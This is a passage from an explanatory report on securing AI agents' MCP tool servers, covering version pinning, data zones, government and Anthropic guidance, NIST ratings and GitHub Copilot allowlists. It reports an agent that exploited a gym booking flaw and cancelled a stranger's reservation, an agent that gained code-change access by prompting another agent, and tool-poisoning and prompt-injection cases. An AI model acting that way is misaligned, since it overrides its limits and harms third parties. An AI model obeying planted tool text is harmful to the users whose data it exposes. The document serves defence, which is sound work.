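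The sorting rule should determine who reviews a change and how quickly, but the changed tool should not run until the review is finished. A server reports its own version number, so an attacker who changes a tool's description can raise the version number too. The malicious release of postmark-mcp also had a new version number. With a local server, the agent can keep using the old version during the review. With a remote server, the old version may no longer exist, and withholding the changed tool then causes false denials until the review is finished, even for a spelling correction.

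If a change is unexplained, the operator should also check what the agent has done since the tool list last matched the approved one. In the WhatsApp case, the evidence would have been in the WhatsApp server's log, because the agent never called the malicious tool. The security team therefore has to check the logs of every server in the session.

*SchemaCaps* reduces the number of alarms differently, by asking for approval only when a new input format gives the agent more authority. The paper acknowledges that a server can then change its behaviour without needing approval if it alters only the description. The WhatsApp demonstration changed only a description, so it would have passed this check. For sensitive workloads, hashing the full definition seems worth the extra alarms.

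### Blocking unpinned servers everywhere or only in sensitive work

The simplest policy is to block every unpinned server. It doesn't depend on classifying workloads correctly, which matters because a local server can often reach data unrelated to its task. With MCPoison, the replaced command could have used any cloud credentials on the developer's computer, even if the project containing it was unimportant. If the clinic's leaflet-writing agent runs on a computer that also holds patient files, an unpinned server started for the leaflet may be able to read those files.

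Applied strictly, however, this policy also bans every remote server that another company runs, because the clinic cannot pin that company's code. The leaflet agent would lose the web search it needs for up-to-date vaccination advice. It would gain little protection if it had no access to patient data.

Blocking unpinned servers only for sensitive work keeps the web search available. This is reasonable if the leaflet agent runs in a separate container or on another computer, with its own credentials and no access to patient files. A malicious update could then spoil a leaflet or steal a draft. If both agents share an account on one computer, the policy protects very little, because the unpinned server can reach patient files whichever agent started it.

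The clinic can combine the two policies. Adding a version number to a launch command takes a few seconds, so the clinic can require it for every local package and enforce this through company settings. Reading the code of each release takes much longer. The clinic could reserve that work for servers that handle patient data, and move the leaflet agent's servers to new releases after a two-week wait.

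For remote servers, the clinic could let the patient-data agent connect only to companies that already hold the data, such as its booking system supplier. A change to that supplier's server would expose less new information than a change to an unrelated company's server. The changed server could still mislead the agent through an altered tool definition or an instruction planted in a result, so the clinic would also need to check the tool definitions and limit what the agent can do with its other tools.

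## The six-agency advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks

The clinic could avoid most of these choices by never giving an agent access to patient data. Six government cyber security agencies give roughly that advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The directorate's partners were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

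A task must be both low-risk and non-sensitive, so secrecy alone is again too narrow a test. At the clinic, the rule would allow the agent that drafts leaflets but probably not the one that moves appointments, since a list of who is seeing which doctor is health information. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive job needs an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping the process may carry less risk. For example, an ordinary online booking form lets patients move their own appointments without a model that planted text could mislead.

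### Widening access in phases

The same guidance recommends "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy". An operator starts the agent in a sandbox or with a restricted set of functions, keeps evaluating it, and uses the results to decide whether to expand or reduce its access.

This could fit with the rule about low-risk tasks in two ways, and the wording supports both. Perhaps every phase stays within low-risk work, so that the leaflet agent may progress from drafting text to publishing it but never opens a patient's file. Or perhaps low-risk work is only the first phase, and a good record eventually justifies sensitive work. Under the advice, developers should make sure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", which leaves open whether a person may move them there. The conclusion advises "beginning with"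 low-risk tasks. Several recommended measures, such as requiring both a person and several agents to approve a high-stakes action, are also designed for agents that do riskier work.

The second reading seems closer to the document as a whole, but it requires a test for when a sensitive task becomes acceptable, and the guidance has none. It doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". The closest it comes to a test is advice to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, without thresholds. The agencies urge caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't name a standard that would be enough to allow sensitive tasks. They also warn that gaps in today's evaluations can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and an operator who took that literally could never justify leaving the first phase.

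CISA (2026) left the advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks out of its own summary of the guidance. It kept the warning against broad access and noted that organisations increasingly use agents in mission-critical environments. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that agents are allowed to do sensitive work under strict controls.

### A low-risk tool connected to a powerful agent

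In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

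This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Even a currency converter could do harm here, because the text it returns enters the context of an agent that can pay suppliers. An operator should therefore rate a server's risk by the most powerful agent that uses it. The organisation in the example had also broken the agencies' main rule before any attack, because approving payments is not a low-risk task.

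Four of the guidance's measures apply to this attack. The first is an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. The compromised tool would have been on the list, so the list would have helped only if the attack changed the tool's version or a later check found the compromise. The agencies also recommend a registry of trusted third-party components. If the registry records which agents use each component, the organisation can disconnect the tool everywhere as soon as it learns of the compromise, though the attacker may have approved some payments by then.

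Putting high-risk agents in separate domains would better contain the damage. For example, an attacker who compromised a tool in the marketing department could not reach the purchasing agent. But this only works if the organisation also keeps unnecessary tools out of the purchasing domain.

The remaining measure is for a central service to authorise each request afresh. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent relies on permissions stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling component uses them to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A new check for each request could have stopped this, but as with the clinic's appointments, it would have to cover the particular request and the person behind it, not just the agent's general permission. The agencies illustrate this with a patching agent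 that is asked to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The request comes from an insider outside the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

### Whether booking a gym class is low-risk

In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew asked an agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he was using OpenClaw, a personal agent program, with Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the agent then discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and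 tested this by removing the first person in line. Andrew asked it to put the person back, but Information Age reports that it could not.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after the story appeared. It described the behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. It repeated the advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other people or third-party services.

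Andrew could have read that advice beforehand and still gone ahead. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the original request as innocuous, which seems right, since the task called for little confidential data and the worst likely outcome was a missed class. The actual harm was also small, but it fell on a stranger and the agent couldn't undo it. The same behaviour would be serious at the clinic, where a receptionist might ask whether a patient could be seen sooner and the agent might cancel somebody else's appointment to find out.

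The purpose of a task is therefore a poor guide to its risk. An operator also has to consider everything the agent could change in the systems it reaches, including changes those systems should block but don't. That is difficult when another company runs the system. Andrew, for example, could not inspect the gym's software.

This case involved no attacker and no malicious server. An allowlist of servers would not have helped, because the agent needed the booking system for its task. A tool server that could only make or cancel Andrew's own bookings would have prevented the removal, provided the agent had no other way to send requests to the gym. A confirmation step that showed whose reservation the agent was about to cancel would also have prevented it.

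The incident supports the agencies' warning that agents behave unexpectedly, but it also shows that their rule does little to help people decide which tasks are safe. It is only one case, which became public because Andrew told a news organisation about it, so it doesn't show how often agents do such things.

### Anthropic's case for accepting limited risk

Anthropic, whose model was involved, agrees that agents bring new risks. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents have more room to misread what a user wants when there is less human oversight. But the company advises other organisations to limit the possible damage and go ahead with using agents.

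Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, sets out this position for heads of security. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and assesses each proposed use of an agent with four questions:

1. What does the agent read that an outsider could have written or altered?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it do if it acted against the operator's intent?
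4. Can the security team see its actions and distinguish them from a user's?

The operator then applies least privilege, starts with a small group of users, and expands access after monitoring the records. Much of this matches the agencies' advice, but this approach allows a sensitive task to go ahead if the answers are good enough. Clinton suggests removing individual actions from an agent's tool list. For example, an operator worried about losing a production database would remove the agent's ability to delete. An agent that handles email and also reads web pages might draft emails to outsiders but leave a person to send them.

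Clinton's main example is an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to security incidents. It could read production logs that contained no personal data, post in Slack, and create documents. The worst outcome the team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived, then used Slack to request a fix from a second agent that could write code. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

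Clinton reasonably concludes that the controls worked and that operators should set limits that don't depend on what today's model can't do. But the agent had gained indirect access to code changes without anyone granting it, which is the kind of drift into riskier work that the agencies want operators to prevent. The original assessment had treated posting in Slack as a minor power, although a Slack message could prompt another agent to act. The case also weakens Clinton's claim that the agent-specific risk is "near zero" when an agent reads nothing an outsider could alter, because by Clinton's own account this agent read no such content and still did something nobody expected.

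### Controls matched to possible damage

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a longer paper on the same approach. Zero trust is a security strategy of verifying every user and program, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network. The paper groups its controls into three tiers, called Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. It also covers compliance in healthcare, finance and government, which implies that agents will work in those fields.

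Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) describes the tiers in more detail, though it calls the upper two Enterprise and Advanced. At the lowest tier, an agent's role determines what it may do, and the system denies everything else. At the highest, the system authorises each action separately, and access expires as soon as the work is finished. This tier is for regulated industries, national security and other settings where a breach would have severe consequences. Pomerium, which sells access controls for agents, calls it "aspirational for most". A small clinic that followed the paper could therefore end up keeping agents away from patient files, as the agencies would advise, because it can't afford the controls that such work requires.

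The two sets of advice differ more clearly on updates. According to Pomerium, the paper recommends automatic updates for infrastructure wherever an organisation could tolerate an outage caused by a faulty update, because waiting for manual approval gives attackers time. It would accept signed updates from a trusted supplier and reject unsigned changes. The agencies want agents to use only versions that someone has verified. For a tool server that handles patient data, the agencies' advice seems safer, since signed code can still be harmful.

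*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a security author, calls the paper's controls competent but compares the paper to a commercial because it names no authors, cites no sources and promotes Anthropic's products. The essay also finds errors in the paper's history of zero trust and its account of US government deadlines. These problems mean that readers cannot check why a control belongs in one tier and not another, but they don't show that the controls fail.

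### The cost of waiting and the cost of going ahead

The best argument for the agencies' rule is that an operator can't sensibly accept a risk it can't estimate. Clinton's team knew its systems well and had given the agent only three tools, yet a new model used them in a way the team had not foreseen. Most organisations know less about their agents than Anthropic does. Where a mistake could expose health records or stop a power station, they may not get a chance to correct their estimate. The agencies therefore put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

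Anthropic's best reply is that a ban doesn't keep agents away from sensitive work. Clinton argues that employees who are refused an agent will connect one anyway, leaving the security team with no record of what it does and usually no way to switch it off. Clinton gives no figures for this, but a receptionist could easily paste patient letters into a personal account to save an hour's typing. A supervised agent with narrow access would be safer than an unsanctioned one.

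A ban also gives up much of what agents are good for. According to Clinton, an internal agent system wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review as of July 2026. It works on temporary machines separated from production credentials, and a person reviews the code before it takes effect. The amount of code is a rough measure of value, but a strict reading of the agencies' rule would exclude a good deal of this work. At the clinic, nearly all the work that takes up staff time, including appointments, referrals and test results, involves patients' details, so an agent confined to leaflets would save very little time. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic estimate how much organisations lose this way.

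Both sides have incentives to take the positions they do. Anthropic earns money when organisations use agents more widely. So does OpenAI, which likewise recommends "governed agent autonomy" with limits that take effect before harm occurs. The agencies are responsible for national security and don't bear the consequences of work left undone.

An operator that wants to go beyond low-risk tasks can write the missing test itself before each phase begins. The clinic might first let its agent see only free appointment times, without names. If the agent makes no logged attempts to reach anything else over a set period, it could then propose changes for a receptionist to confirm. Later it could move appointments alone, as long as staff can restore the old booking before the patient is affected. With each new model, the clinic would return the agent to an earlier phase until it had tested the agent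 again. A person would still have to approve actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a patient's file to an outside address, however well the agent had performed.

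## The NSA proposal to group tool servers by data classification

An operator that lets agents do some sensitive work has to separate that work from the rest. In its May 2026 paper on MCP, the NSA suggested doing this by sorting tools and models into zones according to the data they handle. The NSA was also one of the six agencies that advised limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But when it announced the paper, it acknowledged that organisations already use MCP for sensitive tasks such as looking up personal information (NSA, 2026).

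### Zones, local servers and outgoing filters

The NSA calls zones "one practical strategy" and describes them in only a few sentences. Publicly available tools, such as a weather service, go in a zone for public data. The operator separates tools that handle regulated information, such as health or financial records, and explicitly controls access to them. Models also need to be assigned to a zone, because whatever a tool returns enters the model's context. If another company runs the model, patient data goes to that company even when every tool server is on the operator's premises.

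The NSA advises operators always to prefer a local server for private data, which reduces the risk of a leak because the data doesn't have to pass through another company's server. A local server can still make outgoing connections, though. The rules for Maryland's state employees in *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026) therefore exclude from the local-only tier any server that runs on the user's machine but calls a remote service.

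To block unwanted connections, the NSA proposes a filtering proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The operator lists the outside addresses that servers may contact and the methods they may use, so a server might be allowed to fetch a page from a site but not upload a file to it. The alternative is data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing content for data such as patient numbers. Neither depends on the model's judgement. But a list of addresses can't stop a leak through a permitted one, as Aun and colleagues found with their text-recognition service.

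An ordinary proxy handles the connection without interpreting the tool call sent over it. An MCP-aware proxy, a kind of gateway, reads the call and could let an agent view a record but not delete it. The NSA warned that these products were still limited and maturing, offered only partial protection, and needed caution "especially when handling sensitive data". The July 2026 version of MCP has since made calls easier for a gateway to read, but that doesn't make the products mature. An operator should therefore build its zones from separate machines, credentials and network rules, and add a gateway as an extra check, so that the web agent still can't reach the patient data if the gateway fails.

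Each zone also needs its own copies of the servers it uses. The NSA found that MCP servers often fail to isolate one task's data from another's, and that a client may share messages with several servers at once. An agent's memory can also carry data between tasks, so agents in different zones should not share memory. The agency also urges caution about letting agents discover new tools while they work, unless software checks where a tool comes from or whether the agent may use it. Without such a check, an agent could add a public tool to the patient zone on its own.

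The NSA reports no tests of zones and no estimate of how much work they prevent. It also doesn't explain how to decide which zone a workload belongs in. The choice is easy for a weather report, but harder for an agent that reads nothing confidential yet can restart a hospital's servers.

### Four questions for rating a workload

An operator can make this decision by asking four questions about each workload and rating each answer low, moderate or high, according to the harm that could follow:

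1. What is the most sensitive data the agent can read?
2. What is the most harmful action it can take?
3. Does it read text that outsiders can write, and what could that text lead it to do or report?
4. Where can it send data, and what would the recipients learn?

The highest of the four ratings applies to the whole workload. An average would understate the risk of an agent that reads only public data but can delete a database.

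The ratings should reflect what the agent's tools and credentials allow, regardless of its instructions. If a doctor asks an agent to read one patient's record but the agent's token covers every patient, the operator should rate the agent for access to every patient's record.

The third and fourth questions cover harms that the first two miss. An agent that drafts dosing advice from public web pages has no secrets to leak and can only save a document, but a false web page could lead it to recommend a dangerous dose. Even a read-only search tool discloses its search terms. The answers also help the operator choose a limit. If an agent must read both patient records and letters from strangers, the operator can break the "lethal trifecta" only by removing the route for sending data out.

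### Comparison with the US federal method

US federal agencies have used a similar method since 2004, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Agencies rate each type of information for loss of confidentiality (disclosure), integrity (alteration or destruction) and availability (denial of use), which are much like the three kinds of loss that Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished. The rating is low if the adverse effect of the loss would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life.

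A computer system usually holds several types of information. For each kind of loss, the system takes the highest rating of any type it holds, which NIST calls the "high water mark". In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds live sensor readings and routine office information. Disclosing the readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so they rate high for integrity and availability. The office information rates low for everything. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because details of how the system works would help an attacker.

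NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) reduces the three ratings to one by again taking the highest, so the power plant's system is high-impact. NIST uses the highest rating because one kind of loss usually leads to others. For example, someone who steals a password can use it to alter records. The same reasoning supports rating an agent's workload by the highest of the four answers.

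The first of the four questions corresponds roughly to confidentiality, and the second to integrity and availability. FIPS 199 has no direct equivalent of the other two, because it rates only the possible harm and leaves threats and weaknesses to a separate risk assessment. Two agents with access to the same patient records would get the same rating, even if one also read email from strangers. FIPS 199 also doesn't rate programs separately, because it assumes the information's ratings cover the worst case. That assumption is weaker for an agent, which may hold little information but act on other organisations' systems, as the gym-booking agent did.

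NIST's (2021) guide to applying the standard partly deals with this by taking into account the other systems that someone could reach through the one under review. The guide also rates harm without regard to existing safeguards. An operator rating harm from agents should likewise not lower a rating because a person confirms each action. Removing the agent's access to a tool does justify a new rating, because the agent can no longer use it.

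NIST is developing more specific guidance through a project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, which US federal agencies must now call "Super Intelligence". According to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. When NIST updated the page in October 2026, the only guidance there was a draft outline for predictive AI.

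### Three workloads in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses agents for three kinds of work. The first agent summarises published flu figures for a staff newsletter. The second helps programmers maintain the software that schedules nurses' shifts. The third summarises patients' records for clinicians and can update medication lists. The hospital might rate them as follows:

| Question | Public health research | Internal software work | Patient records |
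|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive data | Published figures: low | Source code and fault reports: moderate | Diagnoses and prescriptions: high |
| Most harmful action | Saving a bad draft: low | Changing the shift software: moderate | Changing a medication list: high |
| Effect of outsiders' text | A wrong figure in the newsletter: low | A harmful change to the code: moderate | A wrong entry in a record: high |
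| Where data can go | Flu search terms to a search company: low | Parts of the code to documentation sites: moderate | Hospital systems only: low |
| **Overall** | **Low** | **Moderate** | **High** |

The patient-records agent reads text written by outsiders even without web access, because records contain letters from other clinics and messages from patients. The agent's low rating for where data can go doesn't lower its overall rating.

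NIST's guide suggests generally rating personal information moderate for confidentiality. The hospital chose high because this agent can search thousands of records. The workload would rate high overall in any case, since a wrong medication list could kill someone.

NIST's moderate level begins at serious harm, so the software work also counts as sensitive. That rating assumes the software agent has no production passwords. If it could log in to the live records database, it would belong in the same zone as the patient-records agent, even if its only job were to fix the shift schedule.

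The hospital then decides which servers each workload may use:

| Server | Public health research | Internal software work | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | Listed documentation sites only | No |
| Unpinned community server | Yes, in a container with no hospital credentials | No | No |
| Pinned ticketing server | No | Yes | No |
| Local records server | No | No | Yes, for the clinician's own patients |

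The research agent can search the whole web because it has nothing confidential to disclose. The programmers' agent needs technical documentation, but a search of the open web could bring in a stranger's instructions while private code is in its context. The outgoing proxy therefore lets it reach only sites on an approved list. This will sometimes block a page that a programmer needs, and someone will have to add the site or look up the answer in a browser.

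The unpinned community server might be a free tool that draws charts. A malicious update could do little harm in the research zone unless the container could reach the hospital's internal network, so the hospital has to block that connection as well. Programmers who want the same tool can ask for a review of one version, which the hospital would then pin.

Pinning the ticketing server doesn't make it suitable for every zone. The research agent doesn't need it. The patient-records agent could use it to report faults, but might copy a patient's details into a ticket that programmers and their agent can read. The hospital therefore blocks the server in that agent's zone and accepts that clinicians will have to report faults themselves.

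Only the patient-records agent can use the records server, and programmers test their software with invented patient records. For each request, the server still has to check whether the clinician may see that patient's record.

Some servers, such as the one in the GitHub demonstration, don't fit neatly into one zone. The hospital could run two copies of such a server in separate zones and give each copy a token for a different kind of repository.

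### A question that needs both a record and the web

A patient develops a rash three weeks after starting a new epilepsy drug. Her doctor asks an agent whether one of her medicines could be the cause, and whether other doctors have recently reported similar cases. To answer, the doctor needs both her medication list, which only the patient-records agent can read, and recent reports, which only the research agent can search for.

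The hospital could bar agents from doing the combined task. The patient-records agent would list the patient's medicines and their start dates, and the doctor would search for reports in a browser. This is easy to set up and keeps strangers' web pages away from an agent that can change medication lists. But the doctor has to do the slowest part of the work, and on a busy day may skip it or paste the record into a personal AI account.

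Another possibility is to divide the work between the two agents, with a person reviewing what passes between them:

1. The patient-records agent writes a search question without the patient's name, exact age, dates or location.
2. The doctor reads the question and approves the exact text that will leave the patient zone.
3. The research agent, which has never seen the record, searches the web and writes an answer with references.
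4. The doctor reads the answer beside the record and decides what it means for the patient.

Removing the name may not be enough to protect the patient. The University of Maryland, Baltimore treats data without names as confidential if the group it describes is small or unusual, or if someone could realistically work out who the people are. "Rash after a common epilepsy drug" describes many people, but adding a rare disease and two unusual medicines might narrow it to one. The doctor has to judge how much detail the search can safely include, and each detail removed makes the results less relevant.

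The answer carries a different risk. The NSA describes how text planted in one agent's output can pass to the next agent, which mistakes it for instructions. It recommends treating every output as untrusted, even if it comes from a component the operator has already vetted. In the fourth step, the answer therefore goes to the doctor and not to the patient-records agent. If the hospital wanted that agent to use the answer, it could first remove the agent's ability to change records for the rest of the session. It could also limit the answer to fixed fields, such as the drug, the reaction and the number of reported cases, and have software reject anything else.

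Dividing the work keeps most of the benefit of the web search, but takes up the doctor's time twice. It also works badly for questions that develop during the search. If the research agent finds that the reaction is more common in people with kidney disease, it can't check the patient's kidney results, so the doctor has to approve a second question, and perhaps a third. A doctor who approves twenty of these a day may stop reading them closely.

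The hospital could also keep a local copy of the medical literature in the patient zone. A separate program would download new articles each night, and the patient-records agent would search the copy through a pinned server with no outgoing connection. The agent could then use the whole record, including the kidney results and the rare disease, without anyone reviewing the search terms. This setup would probably give the best answer to this question if the local copy included the reports.

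A local copy costs money for licences, storage and upkeep. It will lack articles the hospital hasn't paid for and safety warnings published since the last download. A published article could also contain planted instructions. Without an outgoing connection, the agent couldn't follow them to send the record to a stranger, but it could still change the record. The literature search should therefore run in a read-only session.

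For a large hospital, the local copy seems best for common questions about medicines, because staff ask them often enough to justify the cost. The reviewed handoff suits questions about recent events, as long as the doctor can phrase them without identifying anyone. If that isn't possible, the hospital should refuse the combined task and leave the doctor to search for whatever can safely be disclosed. A small clinic may not be able to afford the literature, so it would have to rely on the handoff more often.

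### Wrong labels

Zones depend on someone labeling data and servers correctly. As with allowlists, people notice a mistake that blocks access sooner than one that allows it. If the hospital labels a folder of patient letters as less sensitive than it is, every agent keeps working normally, and the error may go unnoticed until there is a leak.

That is a reason to start with the higher rating when in doubt, as Maryland's rules do for servers. The rules place servers in three tiers that determine how strictly a server must authenticate its users. The top tier is for any server that can change something or that handles confidential data, and for any server that the state's security office can't confirm is read-only. The office assigns the tier itself and doesn't accept one declared by the staff who want the server. Bhatt adds that the tier doesn't affect the controls for classified data, so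 a server with strong authentication doesn't automatically get permission to handle patient records.

Rating everything high would also be a mistake. Rogers and Silva (2024) warn in *Data Classification Policy* that giving data more protection than it needs uses up resources and can reduce access for people who need it. They divide Maryland's data into four levels, from public to restricted, with health records in the third, and make the data's owner responsible for its label. A hospital could combine this with the rule for servers by having the head of medical records label the records, since that person knows what they contain, and having the security team rate the servers.

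Software can help find unlabelled data, but it can't determine the right label from the fields alone. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early draft, describes three lists that all contain names, addresses and phone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of retirement benefit applicants and one of undercover police officers. A program that searches for phone numbers would treat all three alike. A hospital has the same problem with a list of people who attended a public lecture and a list of people who attended an HIV clinic.

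### Mixed data and harmless items that add up

When data with different classification levels is stored together, the usual rule is to apply the highest level to all of it. Coppin State University's *Data Classification Policy* has this rule and bans all AI use of data in its most restricted category. Applying the highest level is safe but can block a lot of ordinary work. One patient letter in a shared folder of 500 technical documents would put the whole folder off limits to the programmers' agent. Moving the letter is better than making an exception for the folder, because an exception would also cover the next letter that someone saves there.

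Fixed zones don't detect mixing that happens after the labels are set. For example, a nurse who reports a software fault might attach a screenshot that shows a patient's name. The ticketing server would then supply patient data to an agent in the software zone, even though the server's version, tools and label haven't changed. A system that raised a session's label when the agent read sensitive data could respond to this. The hospital can reduce the problem by scanning attachments for patient numbers and by giving the software agent attachments only when it needs them.

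Taking the highest level also fails when items are more sensitive together than any of them is alone. NIST calls this aggregation and gives the example of an account number, which matters more once it is linked to a person. Rogers and Silva note that separate pieces of data can identify someone when combined, and so belong at a higher level. In the hospital's software zone, one ticket might give the version of a program, another its network address, and another the night when staff will turn off monitoring for maintenance. Each seems routine, but an attacker who read all three would know where and when to break in.

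A programmer might never read those three tickets together, but an agent can read and summarise thousands in an hour. The hospital should therefore rate the combined data a workload can collect, as well as each source separately. It could also limit how many records the agent may read in one session. A limit of 50 tickets would rarely interfere with fixing a single fault, but would prevent the agent from finding a pattern across a year of faults. Programmers might reasonably want that analysis, and someone could run it in a zone with no outgoing connection.

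### Servers that take on new data after approval

A server can also end up in the wrong zone when its use changes. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later uses to process information about the people or equipment at each location. The original approval was reasonable for weather data, but nobody reviewed the new use.

Pinning may not catch this kind of change. Suppose the hospital's complaints department starts using the ticketing system, and patients' complaints appear beside the software faults. The server still runs the approved code and sends the approved tool definitions, so every pin matches, but the programmers' agent can now read about patients' treatment.

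Maryland's rules deal with only part of the problem. They require another review when a server with read-only tools gains a tool that can change something, or when a local server gains a network connection. They don't list new data as a trigger, although a server that handles confidential data belongs in the top tier. If someone added health records to a read-only server, its label would be wrong, but none of the listed triggers would prompt a review.

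The hospital could approve a specific version of each server for named data sources and workloads, and give it a credential that opens only those sources. Anyone who wanted to connect the ticketing server to a separate complaints database would have to request a new credential, which would trigger the review. This wouldn't help if the complaints department used the existing ticket database, so the owner of that database would also have to report new uses. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of servers and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised ones, which would help the hospital find servers that never went through approval.

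Sensitivity can also fall with time. NIST's guide gives the example of contract information that is rated moderate during the contract and low once it is complete. At the hospital, unpublished flu figures might belong in a restricted zone until the official release and in the research zone afterwards. If nobody lowers the rating, the research agent still won't be able to get the figures after they are public.

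## How GitHub Copilot and Microsoft restrict tool servers

The hospital's table of permitted servers has no effect until software enforces it. The application that starts or contacts the servers can do this, and GitHub offers such a control for GitHub Copilot, its AI coding assistant. An application can even block a server running on a programmer's laptop, whose traffic doesn't pass through a network gateway. For its own staff, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, prefers to use a gateway, which can check calls from many applications, including those that have no list of their own.

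### GitHub's three controls

The simplest control in GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* is an on/off policy for MCP across all Copilot applications. GitHub recommends leaving MCP on and, if necessary, limiting people to an approved list of servers.

GitHub prefers that companies keep that list in a managed settings file, which administrators can store in a private repository. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot downloads the file each time someone signs in, refreshes it every hour and gives it priority over that person's own settings. In August 2026 GitHub added lists of allowed and denied servers to the file. If there is an allowed list, Copilot blocks every server that isn't on it, and a denied entry overrides an allowed one.

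The older method is a registry, a catalogue of approved servers that the company hosts itself. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* describes two settings an administrator can choose: "Allow all", under which the registry only helps people find servers, and "Registry only", which should block any server not in the registry.

| | On/off policy | Managed settings file | Custom registry |
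|---|---|---|---|
| What Copilot checks | Whether MCP is on | Name, web address or launch command | Name or ID |
| Where it works | All Copilot applications | Copilot app, command line, VS Code, JetBrains editors, some cloud sessions | Command line, VS Code, JetBrains editors, Visual Studio, Eclipse, Xcode |
| Status | Available | Available | Preview |

GitHub calls the registry weaker because users can bypass it by editing a configuration file. If the hospital's registry contains a server called hospital-tickets, a programmer could change the file on their laptop so that hospital-tickets starts a different program, and Copilot would still find the name in the registry. In *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), GitHub planned better matching of local servers for that October. But GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* still lists name matching as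 a limitation, and GitHub no longer prioritizes the feature.

Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns that the registry restricts nothing if VS Code has no stored copy of the registry policy and can't download one. With managed settings, an administrator can require a fresh download whenever Copilot starts. VS Code then blocks Copilot until the download succeeds, so a network fault stops programmers from using it.

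### What an entry can match

The hospital could allow its documentation server and one version of its ticketing server with this list:

```
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://docs.hospital.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "hospital-tickets@2.3.1"] }
  ]
}
```

The first entry matches a remote server by its web address. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* explains that Copilot converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so an unusual spelling of a blocked address doesn't get through. The asterisk allows any path on that host. This is safe if the hospital controls the whole host, but on a hosting service where customers share one address, it would also approve other customers' servers.

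The second entry matches a local server by its launch command. Copilot compares the command and every argument exactly, so it blocks `hospital-tickets` without a version and blocks version 2.3.2 until an administrator changes the list. A company can therefore enforce version pins on every laptop. The list would also stop a swap like the one in the MCPoison attack, because the new command would not match and the attacker could not edit the company's list from inside the project.

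But Copilot enforces only the command the administrator wrote. GitHub's example allows a browser-control server with `@latest` in its command and another server with no version. An administrator who copied that example would approve every future release of both. For the coding agent Amp, *MCP Registry Allowlist* specifies that approval applies to a package's name and not its version, so an operator can't use that registry to block launches that don't pin a version.

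An entry can also match the name that a user gives a server. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes this as a convenience, "not a security control", because anyone can rename a server. VS Code reduces this risk by requiring local servers to match a command once the list contains a command entry, and remote servers to match an address once it contains an address entry.

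GitHub exempts its own built-in servers from the denied list. These include the GitHub MCP server, which leaked private data in Invariant Labs' demonstration. A hospital that wants to restrict that server in Copilot has to use narrower tokens or fewer tools.

### Applications outside the list

GitHub (2026) warns customers that their governance "is only as strong as its least-covered surface". The first version of the allowlist covered the Copilot app, the command line and VS Code, and GitHub extended it to JetBrains editors on 18 August (GitHub, 2026). It does not cover Visual Studio, Eclipse or Xcode, so the hospital would have to rely on the weaker registry there or turn MCP off.

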